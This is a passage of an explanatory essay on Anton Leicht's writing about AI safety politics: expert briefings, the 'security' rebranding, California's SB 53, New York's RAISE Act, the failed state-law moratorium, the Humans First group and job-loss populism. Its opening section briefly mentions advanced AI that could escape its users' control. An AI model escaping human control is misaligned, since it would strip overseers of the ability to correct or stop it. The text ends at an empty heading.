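# Anton Leicht on the political coalitions around AI safety and the risk of backlash

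## Why Leicht thinks the early strategy of AI safety advocates stopped working

Anton Leicht writes about the politics of artificial intelligence. He is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and writes a weekly newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. The Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Anton Leicht*, lists earlier work in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the European Union, a master's degree in philosophy and public policy, and a doctoral dissertation on democratic oversight of AI agents. His page at the Roots of Progress Institute, *Anton Leicht*, mentions that he has also worked as a lobbyist. This experience shows in his essays, where he judges a policy proposal largely by how much supporting it would hurt a politician.

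Many of those essays concern AI safety advocates, the people and groups who want governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, such as systems that help terrorists make pathogens or that escape their users' control. Leicht often calls them "safetyists". He thinks the risks are real but objects to the advocates' politics. In February 2025 he argued that the approach that had brought them successes in 2023 no longer worked, and that the obvious substitutes would make things worse.

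### The camps

Much of the money and staff for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. AI safety advocates' most direct opponents are the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI quickly and with little regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has been their most prominent voice around the White House. Accelerationists overlap with the tech right, the technology executives and investors who aligned with the Republican Party around the 2024 election.

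The tech right shares the Republican Party with a populist right that dislikes it and distrusts large technology companies. The populists include Senator Josh Hawley and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, whom Blaze Media quotes complaining that "the tech bros run the deal". Democrats are also split. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez connect AI with billionaires, lost jobs and environmental damage, while a moderate like Governor Gavin Newsom of California has to consider his state's technology donors. Labor unions, which worry about automation, are usually closer to the left on this.

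Two terms come up constantly in these fights. Preemption is when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Salience is how much importance voters and politicians give an issue, whichever side they take. If voters favor strict AI rules but don't consider them when deciding how to vote, the issue has support but low salience.

### Briefing leaders before they had opinions

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, politicians suddenly needed someone to explain it to them. Few people could, and many of those who could were also worried about where the technology was going. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht describes the explanation and the worry as a package deal. A minister who asked a leading researcher for the facts also heard that researcher's view of the dangers, and had no earlier opinion that conflicted with it.

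Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. After repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates, Sunak's government founded an AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models, and in November 2023 it hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Other countries founded their own institutes. The Bletchley meeting and a later one in Seoul produced commitments and a scientific report on the risks.

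Leicht still thinks well of the institutes. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that they brought expertise into governments with little opposition, because an industry has little reason to organize against a body that does not yet regulate it. The British commitments mostly survived a change from a Conservative to a Labour government. He was more critical of attempts in the same years to pass binding rules, because a rule against a danger that has not yet appeared creates paperwork immediately but no visible benefit for years. The warnings that justify such a rule can also become outdated. Some advocates had used AI-designed pathogens to make the risk vivid. When evidence later suggested that the models of the time added little to that danger, these advocates lost credibility with the officials they had alarmed.

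By early 2025, in Leicht's account, advocates could not repeat the Sunak approach in any country that mattered much to AI, because politicians had stopped feeling ignorant. They knew more than they had in 2023, but less than they thought. Leicht, who has briefed politicians himself, finds it much more frustrating to brief one who mistakenly considers himself an expert than one who feels ignorant.

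The experts' reputations had also changed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the bill as setting baseline documentation and review requirements for the largest AI companies and a very narrow class of models. Large parts of the industry fought it hard, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The fight left a public record of who had supported and opposed the bill. An aide preparing a senator for a meeting could quickly look up an expert's position, and the expert no longer passed for a neutral scientist. Republicans, meanwhile, had come to associate AI safety with Biden-era technology regulation, so even a well-made national security argument for it reminded them that Democrats had wanted the same thing a year before.

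It is unclear how much of the strategy's decline comes from the method itself and how much from the 2024 election. The summit series reached Paris in February 2025 as the "AI Action Summit", where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, lists several possible causes for the turn, including changes of government and a stronger sense of competition over AI. Had the Democrats won in 2024, the experts' known loyalties might have helped them gain some access to government. Leicht grants that the swing against Democrats and against regulation did real harm, but he argues that a cause with political roots would have had something to fall back on.

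### Three kinds of leverage the advocates lacked

Once politicians have heard the case for AI safety, they need a reason to prioritize it, and the obvious source of that reason is voters. AI safety polls well when people are asked about it directly, but it doesn't show up when they rank the issues that matter to them, and neither do the larger worries that advocates might attach it to. Accelerationists could link their position to growth, cutting bureaucracy or staying ahead of China, which politicians already believed would win votes. Leicht traces the safety advocates' weakness with voters to an early decision by effective altruists to build an elite movement. The resulting organizations wrote for influential people, and he doubts that their leaders, style or even arguments would carry over easily to a mass audience.

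This part of the diagnosis has become outdated fastest. By August 2026, Leicht was telling Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that AI was becoming a large public issue, although many politicians were "still hiding" until the midterm elections showed them what voters wanted. However, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expects the public to worry mostly about issues such as job prospects or the power of technology billionaires, with the advocates' own subject, catastrophic risk, making up a small part of public concern.

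A party's support can substitute for support from voters. If a position is part of a party's platform, its supporters can wait for the party to win and then pass laws that are usually hard to repeal in full. AI safety didn't have this kind of party support in early 2025. Leicht observed that no notable Democrat had campaigned on AI regulation, that few answered Vance's remarks in Paris, and that few tried to protect the American AI Safety Institute or Biden's executive order. Republicans still treated safety as a Democratic project. Leicht calls this the "worst of both worlds" because the issue was "Dem-coded" enough for Republicans to retaliate against it, but too marginal among Democrats for them to pass safety laws when they next held power.

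A proposal can also pass because it attracts little attention. Political writers use the term "Secret Congress" for quiet bipartisan lawmaking on subjects that get little press coverage. It works only for measures that carry little political risk, because as soon as one party sees an advantage in attacking a bill, it draws public attention to it. Leicht thinks many safety proposals are politically risky in this way. Opponents can present them as slowing growth or helping China, and a Republican who votes for one has to explain why he is supporting something that looks like Biden's agenda.

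An accident sometimes revives support for a cause that warned of the danger. In the United States, support for nuclear power fell sharply after the accident at Three Mile Island. Leicht does not think AI safety advocates can plan on a similar accident helping them, since AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", and the first serious accident might also be the catastrophe they wanted to prevent.

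### A new name for the same agenda

After the 2024 election, many advocates concluded that they should learn to "speak Republican", and one popular idea was to present AI safety as AI security. Leicht objects that people would notice the rebranding. He imagines Paulus, head of AI security, arguing in Congress for limits on open-source models and warning about loss of control, and looking a lot like Saulus, the head of AI safety who had made the same case for years. Leicht expects someone to ask Paulus what the difference is, and thinks he needs an answer beyond Republicans' liking for the word "security".

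Leicht therefore thinks the advocates have to change their agenda before they change its name. He asked which of their 2023 demands they would give up, and noticed that hardly anyone was discussing it. Some had added secure data centers and tough export controls to their list of demands, but this had not removed the partisan label. A security platform also tends to feed an arms race between states over AI, which many advocates had long feared.

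Three months later, in *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht widened the argument from safety groups to AI policy organizations in general. He describes groups that had focused on left-of-center themes during the Biden years and now added phrases about beating China to their proposals. The timing was bad, since everybody courts a new administration. They also often did it badly, because the field was young, many of its people had recently moved from San Francisco to Washington, and few had any history in party politics. A group that gets caught doing this loses its standing as a source of neutral expertise and gains no political friends.

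Leicht also argued that groups newly siding with Republicans have to make a visible sacrifice to convince them, usually by damaging their relations with Democrats. He thought these groups would most likely fail with both parties, changing nothing in Republican policy while still sounding too right-wing for the Democrats who would one day return to office. He saw harm to policy as well. When the Trump administration scrapped Biden's rules on exporting AI chips and opened the way for large sales to the Middle East, it justified the decision with the same talk of winning the AI race that policy groups had been endorsing for months, even though most of those groups opposed the decision.

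This argument assumes that advocates will have a later period in which to use the credibility they save. Leicht acknowledges that readers who expect AI systems to improve themselves so rapidly that policy ends within a few years may be right to dismiss most of the essay. In May 2025, he thought that scenario too unlikely to justify recklessness. By July 2026, he was writing in *The Flood* that "takeoff is happening now", meaning the steep phase of AI progress, which makes the exception harder to ignore. But he still expected the 2028 presidential primaries to matter a great deal, so there was still a case for saving some credibility.

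Later events support Leicht fairly well on the word "security". Concern about dangerous AI did reach security officials in a Republican administration, including some with no past in the safety movement. In the same July essay, he names two of them, Emil Michael and Sean Cairncross, both hawks who are unlikely to be mistaken for effective altruists.

Some safety advocates saw alternatives to disguise and retreat. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes three kinds of work for times when governments have lost interest. Advocates can keep trying to raise interest among officials or the public. They can take the level of interest as given and look for measures that also serve a goal the government already has. An innovation ministry, for instance, might pay for a body that tracks AI capabilities because it wants to spot new industries,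 and a government with no view on extreme risk still has reason to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on its power grid. Advocates can also write regulation for when an incident changes the political mood. Whittlestone insists that the overlap with other goals be genuine and warns against promoting safety under false pretenses, which is close to Leicht's own complaint about Paulus. They differ mostly in temperament, as Whittlestone expects political interest to return and Leicht worries about what advocates will have done to their reputation by then.

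### Poisoned wins, and two states that passed laws anyway

Leicht's second warning was that a movement that has been losing will want victories to show its funders and members. He saw three such temptations in early 2025. Advocates could press for the strictest enforcement of whatever survived from 2023. They could back state legislation, perhaps with another fight like SB 1047. Or they could join campaigns with people who opposed AI for different reasons, such as industries afraid of automation or environmentalists fighting data centers.

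He thought these wins would do advocates more harm than good, because they achieved little and advocates would be blamed for them long afterwards. The leading AI companies were powerful and had federal backing, so he doubted that "Texas legislation will meaningfully shape the nature of the singularity", the imagined point where AI progress outruns human control. Meanwhile, whenever a state law drove a start-up away, opponents would have a news story to use against advocates in the next big fight. He suggested that advocates might even publicly distance themselves from the kind of bill that others associated with them.

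California went ahead on September 29, 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Mintz, *Charting the Future of AI Governance*, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish their plans for mitigating catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowing employees. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the first state bill designed for potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose sponsor, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress.

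The backlash Leicht predicted did come, in part. While SB 53 awaited its final vote, Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that the White House saw the bill as another reason to block state regulation of AI. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which attempted to preempt state AI laws, once it was clear that both states would have their laws. But the two safety laws can't account for much of the campaign against state regulation. "Another reason" implies that the White House already had some. Congress had debated and dropped a moratorium on state AI laws that summer, before either law existed, and state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

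The state laws, however, turned out to be more valuable than Leicht had allowed. In January 2026 he explained that congressional Democrats could wait, partly because they did not expect a federal bill to offer more than SB 53 and the RAISE Act already did. By July a draft bill in the House proposed a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, which he now described as strong. His March 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue* makes transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection "on the state, federal and international level" the first step in his own plan for AI policy. These measures are close to those in SB 53, and he wrote that this step was going pretty well.

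The advice to stay away from state legislatures was wrong. Democrats in Washington may have had little interest in AI safety, but Democratic governors in two large states signed AI safety bills into law, which also weakens the "worst of both worlds" argument.

Leicht's account of why some measures pass holds up better, because SB 53 required little. It asked for disclosure, whereas SB 1047 had been more punitive, and it was weakened further before it passed. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that late amendments to the California and New York bills removed powerful provisions on liability, transparency and financial remedies, and that California also weakened a duty to report hacking. New York's legislature kept stiff fines, but the version that became law was, in Leicht's word, "weakened". Before that, *Consider calling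 the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong aimed at safety advocates, argued that the New York bill was not strictly better than California's. Its threshold for "critical harm" was 100 casualties, against 50 for "catastrophic risk" in SB 53.

The concessions helped SB 53 gain support. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists labor, civil society and AI safety groups among the bill's supporters, along with Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate. Executives at the largest AI companies wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz stayed opposed. This was the kind of broad alliance Leicht had advised against, and it held together for a disclosure law. A disclosure duty on large developers also gives start-ups little reason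 to leave the state, though it is too early to be sure. SB 53 does not test Leicht's separate fear of sprawling state bills that regulate everything at once.

A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, points to a more general problem with advice to wait for a better fight. It criticizes able writers who agree that catastrophic AI risks need targeted rules but oppose each actual bill, including SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The commentary is not about Leicht, but he was open to a similar charge in February 2025, when he told advocates which wins to refuse and put off saying which to seek. He began to answer it a week later in a sequel, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, which called for a more varied set of safety organizations that could take different risks. By 2026 he also had a bargain in mind for Congress: strict rules for a narrow set of frontier AI risks in return for broad preemption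 of state law. SB 53 contains a small version of that bargain, because it binds large developers and also overrides any rules that California's cities and counties might write for frontier models.

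## The attempt to build a popular movement for AI safety

By the summer of 2025, some advocates had concluded from the failure of the 2023 strategy that politicians lacked a reason to care about AI safety, and that advocates would have to organize voters to give them one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers at the pessimistic end of the field, were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful models, was making national headlines in Britain with a campaign against Google DeepMind. MATS, a training program for careers in AI safety, had started steering young people into organizing.

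In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published that September, Leicht urged funders and established organizations to stay away from all of this. He objected to insiders building and funding a movement as a strategy, but later told a critic that he had no objection to people getting involved on their own.

### Why he expected a movement to drift

Catastrophic risk alone moves few voters, so organizers have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies. They need a simple message to unite them. Members commit to specific demands and judge their leaders by them, so they can feel betrayed when the demands change.

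Useful AI safety policy, however, keeps changing, because it depends on things like how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to run models instead of training them. Leicht thinks that if a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 computing operations for training a model, its program would have been unworkable by 2025. The measures that advocates did agree on, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, were too modest to rally anyone.

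A movement can change its demands more easily if its members can see what the demands are for. Road safety campaigners could go from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. But nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction that way, and some apparent victories may be setbacks. For instance, a company that stops releasing its most advanced models may still be using them internally.

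Leicht expected more popular causes to fill this gap and take over the movement, which he calls movement capture. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that meet a general desire for AI regulation but do nothing about catastrophic risk.

Leicht compares such a movement to the Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, which united people who disliked the European Union for very different reasons around one demand. He argues that this coalition could not move on to another issue, and points to the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum. A reader objected that less than a decade later the coalition had regrouped under the same leader over migration and "control", claiming that elites had thwarted Brexit. This is a good objection to the claim that movements can't change their demands. But the reader thought it strengthened Leicht's larger worry, since a pause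 movement that kept expanding its goals and blaming AI elites would probably not produce good policy either.

### How the state-law moratorium fell

Leicht bases the other half of his case on a fight that AI safety advocates had just helped win. In spring 2025, Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to Axios (2025), the first version from Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made federal broadband grants depend on whether a state was pursuing AI rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the ban the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks supported the ban, and the leaders of both chambers did too at first.

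Much of the opposition was Republican. According to Inside Privacy, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban. Children's safety groups and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the ban would block state laws protecting children and performers. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt such laws.

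The deal lasted about a day. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, LawAI published an analysis that night arguing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The exemption covered only state laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, attributes her change of mind to a letter in which 130 organizations raised this problem.

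The populist right joined in on Monday morning. The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports that Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, phoned Steve Bannon at eight and asked for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. Davis told viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. He also texted Trump advice to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). He and Bannon reportedly also called Blackburn's office. Late that day she abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on Tuesday, July 1.

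The margin exaggerates how many senators had changed their minds, because Cruz voted for the amendment once he had lost. Leicht nevertheless credits the ban's defeat to popular opposition, expressed through Bannon and Blackburn. He thinks the opposition worked because politicians believed it was genuine and the ban's supporters had no good response. If safety groups had spent the previous months organizing the populist right, the ban's supporters could have traced the calls to a funded campaign. PauseAI had taken part, but Leicht thinks this did no harm only because its contribution was so small next to Bannon's.

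He therefore warns about astroturfing, which means presenting organized and funded activity as spontaneous public support. A senator who hears from 5,000 activists cares little about their 5,000 votes and treats the activists as a sign of what many more voters think. They stop being a useful sign if somebody recruited and placed them. Leicht feared that once one such effort was exposed, officials would dismiss all public support for AI regulation, including support that would have existed anyway.

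But the opposition to the moratorium was largely organized. Transformer gives much of the credit to campaigning by LawAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the youth advocacy group Encode. Bannon's broadcast began with an activist's phone call. Still, it would have been hard to portray the Heritage Foundation and 17 Republican governors as a front for AI safety donors. The episode suggests that politicians care more about who is visibly making a demand than about whether someone organized it.

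The moratorium's defeat was also only partly a victory for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to compromise when she thought children and performers were protected. Transformer's editor bet that a moratorium blocking only laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, would have passed.

### Radical flanks and narrow groups

Leicht also worried about how protesters would affect the experts. Political scientists and sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way radicals can help moderates who share their broad aims by making them look reasonable, or harm them by discrediting them. Leicht reads much of the research, including work on environmental protest, as showing that vocal activists can help moderates as long as people see the two groups as clearly distinct.

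He doubted that AI safety could meet this condition. Most people know little about the field, so a visible protest would shape their idea of it. The same donors would probably fund both the movement and the policy organizations, so an opponent could look up a research institute's grants and connect it to a protester's worst remark.

In *Press Play To Continue*, which argues against a pause, Leicht added that the effect also requires moderates who want a milder version of the same thing. He saw no such moderates after the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data center bill, which moderate Democrats rejected outright. Climate activists can welcome almost any measure that cuts emissions, but he thinks a weaker pause could move AI development abroad and leave everyone less safe.

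His alternative is a mix of narrow organizations, each with its own constituency. His model is Encode, because it was a youth group that also worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Workers or artists could have similar groups. Such a group is harder to capture, and its mistakes are less likely to damage safety organizations, since the public doesn't see it mainly as a safety group. But catastrophic risk isn't its main concern. These allies are most useful when everyone wants to stop the same bill, as in July 2025, and may be less useful when advocates need votes for a rule about dangerous models.

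### The case for a mass base

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argues that advocates have little to lose by reaching out. It cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad, came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. If the issue is already at the bottom of the list, it may need a coalition with other causes to get into legislation at all. (Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, is also Transformer's main funder.)

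Alexander McCoy, then an organizer at a new group called Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that organized constituencies would shape the result. He saw job losses, surveillance and data centers as symptoms of an unaccountable concentration of power, which safety advocates also feared. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, wants advocates to start from the worries people already have. Leicht, whom the article also quotes, admitted there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else and that he had no solution to it.

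McCoy's diagnosis makes the causes sound more closely related than they are. One reader replied at Transformer that losing control of an AI system is a different problem from a company gaining too much power. A law that protects jobs or limits billionaires' influence could leave the risk of losing control unchanged. Still, Leicht's narrow groups have the same limitation, and McCoy's argument is strongest against advocates who would rather not organize anyone.

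### What happened to Humans First

While Leicht was writing his essay, people at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, were already discussing a movement with Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had worked on Bannon's show. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two of the center's staff incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and that the center lent it money to start. The group went public in March as a nonpartisan organization. McCoy led its left-wing coalition, and Amy Kremer led its right-wing one. Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement, had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

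Humans First was accused of astroturfing almost immediately. In March, about 75 people attended a meeting of the group in a Manhattan church. Half an hour into it, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, Sacks shared an article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel that described the group as a way for effective altruists to reach the right. The post drew more than 21 million views. Allen denied that anyone had "stooged" him, and the center denied that effective altruism was behind the project.

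A month later, Humans First relaunched as a conservative group under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right organize too differently to share a group, but Transformer judged that the accusations also played a significant role. Allen left over the split. The attacks continued after the relaunch. In July, a partisan article by Curtis, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), called the group's conservatism a lie, citing its incorporation records and a Green Party chapter's role in one protest.

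Leicht had predicted this attack quite precisely, but avoiding movement-building might not have prevented it. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025, months before Humans First existed, that Sacks was already blaming "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy for Americans' pessimism about AI. Humans First mainly gave him and his allies better evidence for that accusation.

Suspicion has also fallen on people with no link to safety funders, as Leicht feared. Berger, in *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers*, describes Fox personalities making unsubstantiated claims that foreign money was behind local protests, while other right-wing hosts conceded that much of the opposition was grassroots. But there is little sign that the opposition has lost much leverage. Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, and senators can learn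 this from the poll without relying on activists. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking for mandatory testing and government approval of powerful models. Axios, in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), expected such pressure to become harder for the White House to ignore.

### Capture in both directions

The May letter was about bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, which are central safety concerns. By July, Humans First was holding a national day of protest against data centers. At one protest in New Jersey, Transformer found more than 30 people, few of whom knew much about the group beyond its name. By October, the group had an "America First" platform that included visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Kremer still lobbies Congress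 for AI safety, and many safety advocates also want export controls. Even so, within months of safety researchers starting the group, it had adopted the priorities of its new constituency, much as Leicht had expected.

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. It developed the other way around, because an existing network of activists adopted safety advocates' warning, and the advocates had no movement of their own to lose. The *National Walkout to Freeze AI* puts extinction warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff above its complaints about jobs, climate and surveillance. Irreplaceable's partners include the climate group Sunrise Movement, a nurses' union and Stop the AI Race, which organizes protests against AI companies. The result is close to what McCoy and Sherman hoped for, although nobody knows yet whether the warning would survive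 negotiations over a bill.

"Freeze AI" has also stayed more relevant than one would expect from Leicht's argument about fixed demands, because a general call to slow down doesn't go out of date as a computing threshold does. By September 2026, Irreplaceable could quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that companies must slow the pace, though he was not asking for a freeze.

Turnout has been modest. Irreplaceable's walkout on October 20 reached 50 cities, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported only about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's office. PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally in November, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

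The radical flank faced its hardest test on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 20-year-old suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer argues that organizing gives angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism did not produce the violence one might expect if existential warnings reliably radicalized people. The Center for AI Safety had already dismissed Sherman as its head of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, over a recording in which he talked about burning down AI labs. So far the clearest reputational damage has been to the center itself, which opponents can now attack as the sponsor of a partisan group. It is harder to find an expert organization that lost access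 to officials because of protesters' actions.

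## Job losses, populism and the 2026 bill to halt data center construction

Leicht has long thought that jobs are the popular cause most likely to take over the debate about AI. In *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*, published in August 2025, he gave four reasons why Democrats were more likely than Republicans to turn against AI over job losses.

Democrats who already campaign against large corporations can add AI to their speeches without changing their message. The issue also helps them against Republicans who present themselves as defenders of workers, because the Trump administration has allied itself so publicly with technology executives that Democrats can accuse it of selling workers out.

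Republicans have to answer for whatever AI does while they govern. Leicht compares this to inflation, where a party in power while prices rise convinces nobody with its economic message. Attacking AI would also alienate the tech right, and Republicans would lose a lot of donor money and some appeal among young urban voters.

AI seems to threaten office jobs more than manual ones and junior staff more than senior staff, so the losses would fall mostly on young people in cities, who tend to vote Democratic. Leicht wasn't sure how much this would matter, since fear of losing a job usually affects more votes than actual losses do. But this pattern would let Republican politicians treat job losses as someone else's problem.

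Finally, Republicans could develop their own story about AI and jobs. The administration's AI Action Plan suggested that the country would trade some office work for blue-collar jobs building AI infrastructure. Leicht doubted that this was effective policy, but he thought a few new data center jobs would be enough for campaign events, and that the story matched the administration's case for tariffs.

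He had been less sure of the direction two months earlier. In *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, he thought strategists in both parties might see job losses as a wedge issue that would split the electorate with a majority on their side. He worried more that nobody had a workable proposal. Universal basic income was unpopular, and legal barriers to using AI would make an economy less competitive. He expected politicians to reuse policies they already liked unless experts offered better ideas.

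So far, Republican leaders have behaved much as Leicht predicted, but the party's populist wing has not. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order in August 2026, a White House official told Axios that Democrats wanted to "stifle innovation" (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a camp of religious and populist skeptics who worry about displaced workers. After heavy Republican losses in the November midterms, Senator Hawley urged his colleagues to pass a data center moratorium before they lost their Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A party that presided over the AI boom may be less restrained by that record once it starts losing elections.

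But most of this fight has been about data centers, so the forecast about jobs hasn't really been tested. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti notes a flurry of proposals on data centers and is surprised by how few there are to help workers.

### What jobs do to the rest of AI policy

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, from February 2025, Leicht had explained why he took job losses so seriously. He argued that people notice when they or their friends lose work, that they vote on it, and that every party has practice in promising jobs. At the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, he noted, executives predicted enormous changes to science while reporters kept asking about employment. He expected any AI issue without a clear link to jobs, including catastrophic risk, to struggle for attention.

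This left safety advocates with an awkward choice among three options, and Leicht did not pick one. They could join the workers and industries that AI threatens, as some did when they sought the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047, but that would make them enemies of the tech right. They could side with the technology companies, many of whose hopes for AI they share, but then a later backlash would hurt them too. Or they could stay neutral and risk that no politician would put effort into their proposals.

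### When voters start to care

By April 2026 Leicht was arguing more generally, in *Seductive Salience*, that when an AI issue becomes important to voters, policy starts to follow the state of the economy and older grievances more than the merits of the proposals. Many people in AI policy had assumed that politicians would instead respond to what voters thought of AI policy.

Leicht starts from the premise that AI's effects are hard to see. Its benefits spread thinly through the economy, and few people would credit AI with a slightly higher growth rate, but a wave of layoffs at one company makes a clear story. Voters would therefore know that AI is important without knowing how, and would blame it for unemployment from any source. How far politicians then go depends on whether AI illustrates their main message better than other news does and on how bad people feel about the economy, neither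 of which AI policy experts can control.

There are early signs of this. In August 2026 Leicht told ChinaTalk that companies were already blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

He concludes from this that how to handle an issue depends on whether a roughly right policy would be good enough. He counts help for displaced workers among the issues to prepare for, because politicians will have to act and no large redistribution can pass quietly. He advises the industry to test a message that admits some displacement and offers generous, temporary welfare. He advises people who want active labor policy to persuade likely populists that a higher corporate income tax is better policy than a "token tax" on the amount of AI a firm uses, and just as good politically. A token tax would fall heavily on a firm that keeps all its staff and gives them a lot of AI to work with. (*The Politics of Jobless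 Prosperity*, from the newsletter Free Systems, is more pessimistic and argues that the industry can't pre-empt populism by sketching a new social contract.) Public attention can also help to block a bill, as it did with the moratorium on state laws.

Leicht places international treaties and rules for the most advanced models among the issues to keep quiet. He thinks a slightly wrong policy on these issues can do the opposite of what its supporters want. Heavy restrictions on released models, for instance, could lead companies to keep the strongest ones for internal use. He suggests that industry and safety groups coordinate their political spending to keep politicians from campaigning on such issues while a compromise is still possible.

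Leicht admits that the democratic objection to this plan "keeps me up". He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and that voters can then judge the result. He wants to give the representatives until roughly the next presidential election. This is a fair defense of legislators who work on a complicated subject without making speeches about it, but a weaker defense of donors who pay to keep the subject out of campaigns, since voters can only judge a record they hear about. The plan would also look terrible if a reporter uncovered it.

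Policy made out of public view is not always careful either. In the August interview, Leicht called the federal arrangements for releasing new models "dramatically over-indexed on cyber". Officials' fear of the hacking abilities of one Anthropic model, Mythos, had distorted policy with little pressure from voters. By his account, the Treasury got involved because banks were alarmed. Giving defenders early access to a model helps when they can patch software, but it helps much less when the model can design pathogens.

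### An experiment on politicizing AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when politicians try to make a political issue of AI's economic effects. In a preregistered experiment published by the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They showed respondents competing political narratives about AI and automation, asked them about policy, and measured whether they signed petitions on Change.org.

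Respondents knew little about the technology, expected it to hurt the labor market and wanted governments to act. The narratives moved their policy preferences in the expected directions, but also made them less likely to mobilize and reduced support for the extreme petitions, which left opinion less polarized. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to raise the subject.

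The result counts against Leicht's view that attacking AI over jobs would be an attractive message for Democrats, because a message that persuades people without moving them to act is of limited use in a campaign. It also gives some reason to doubt that politicization must produce extreme demands. Still, reading a narrative in a survey is very different from watching a neighbor lose a job, and the experiment could not show how policy would develop after a year of headlines about job losses.

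Since then, American opinion of AI has become clearly unfavorable. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Ramamurti cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI remains a lower-tier concern but is rising faster than any other issue, and could be a top economic concern when the 2028 presidential primaries begin. If so, there isn't much time left for the quiet compromises Leicht wants.

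### The data center moratorium

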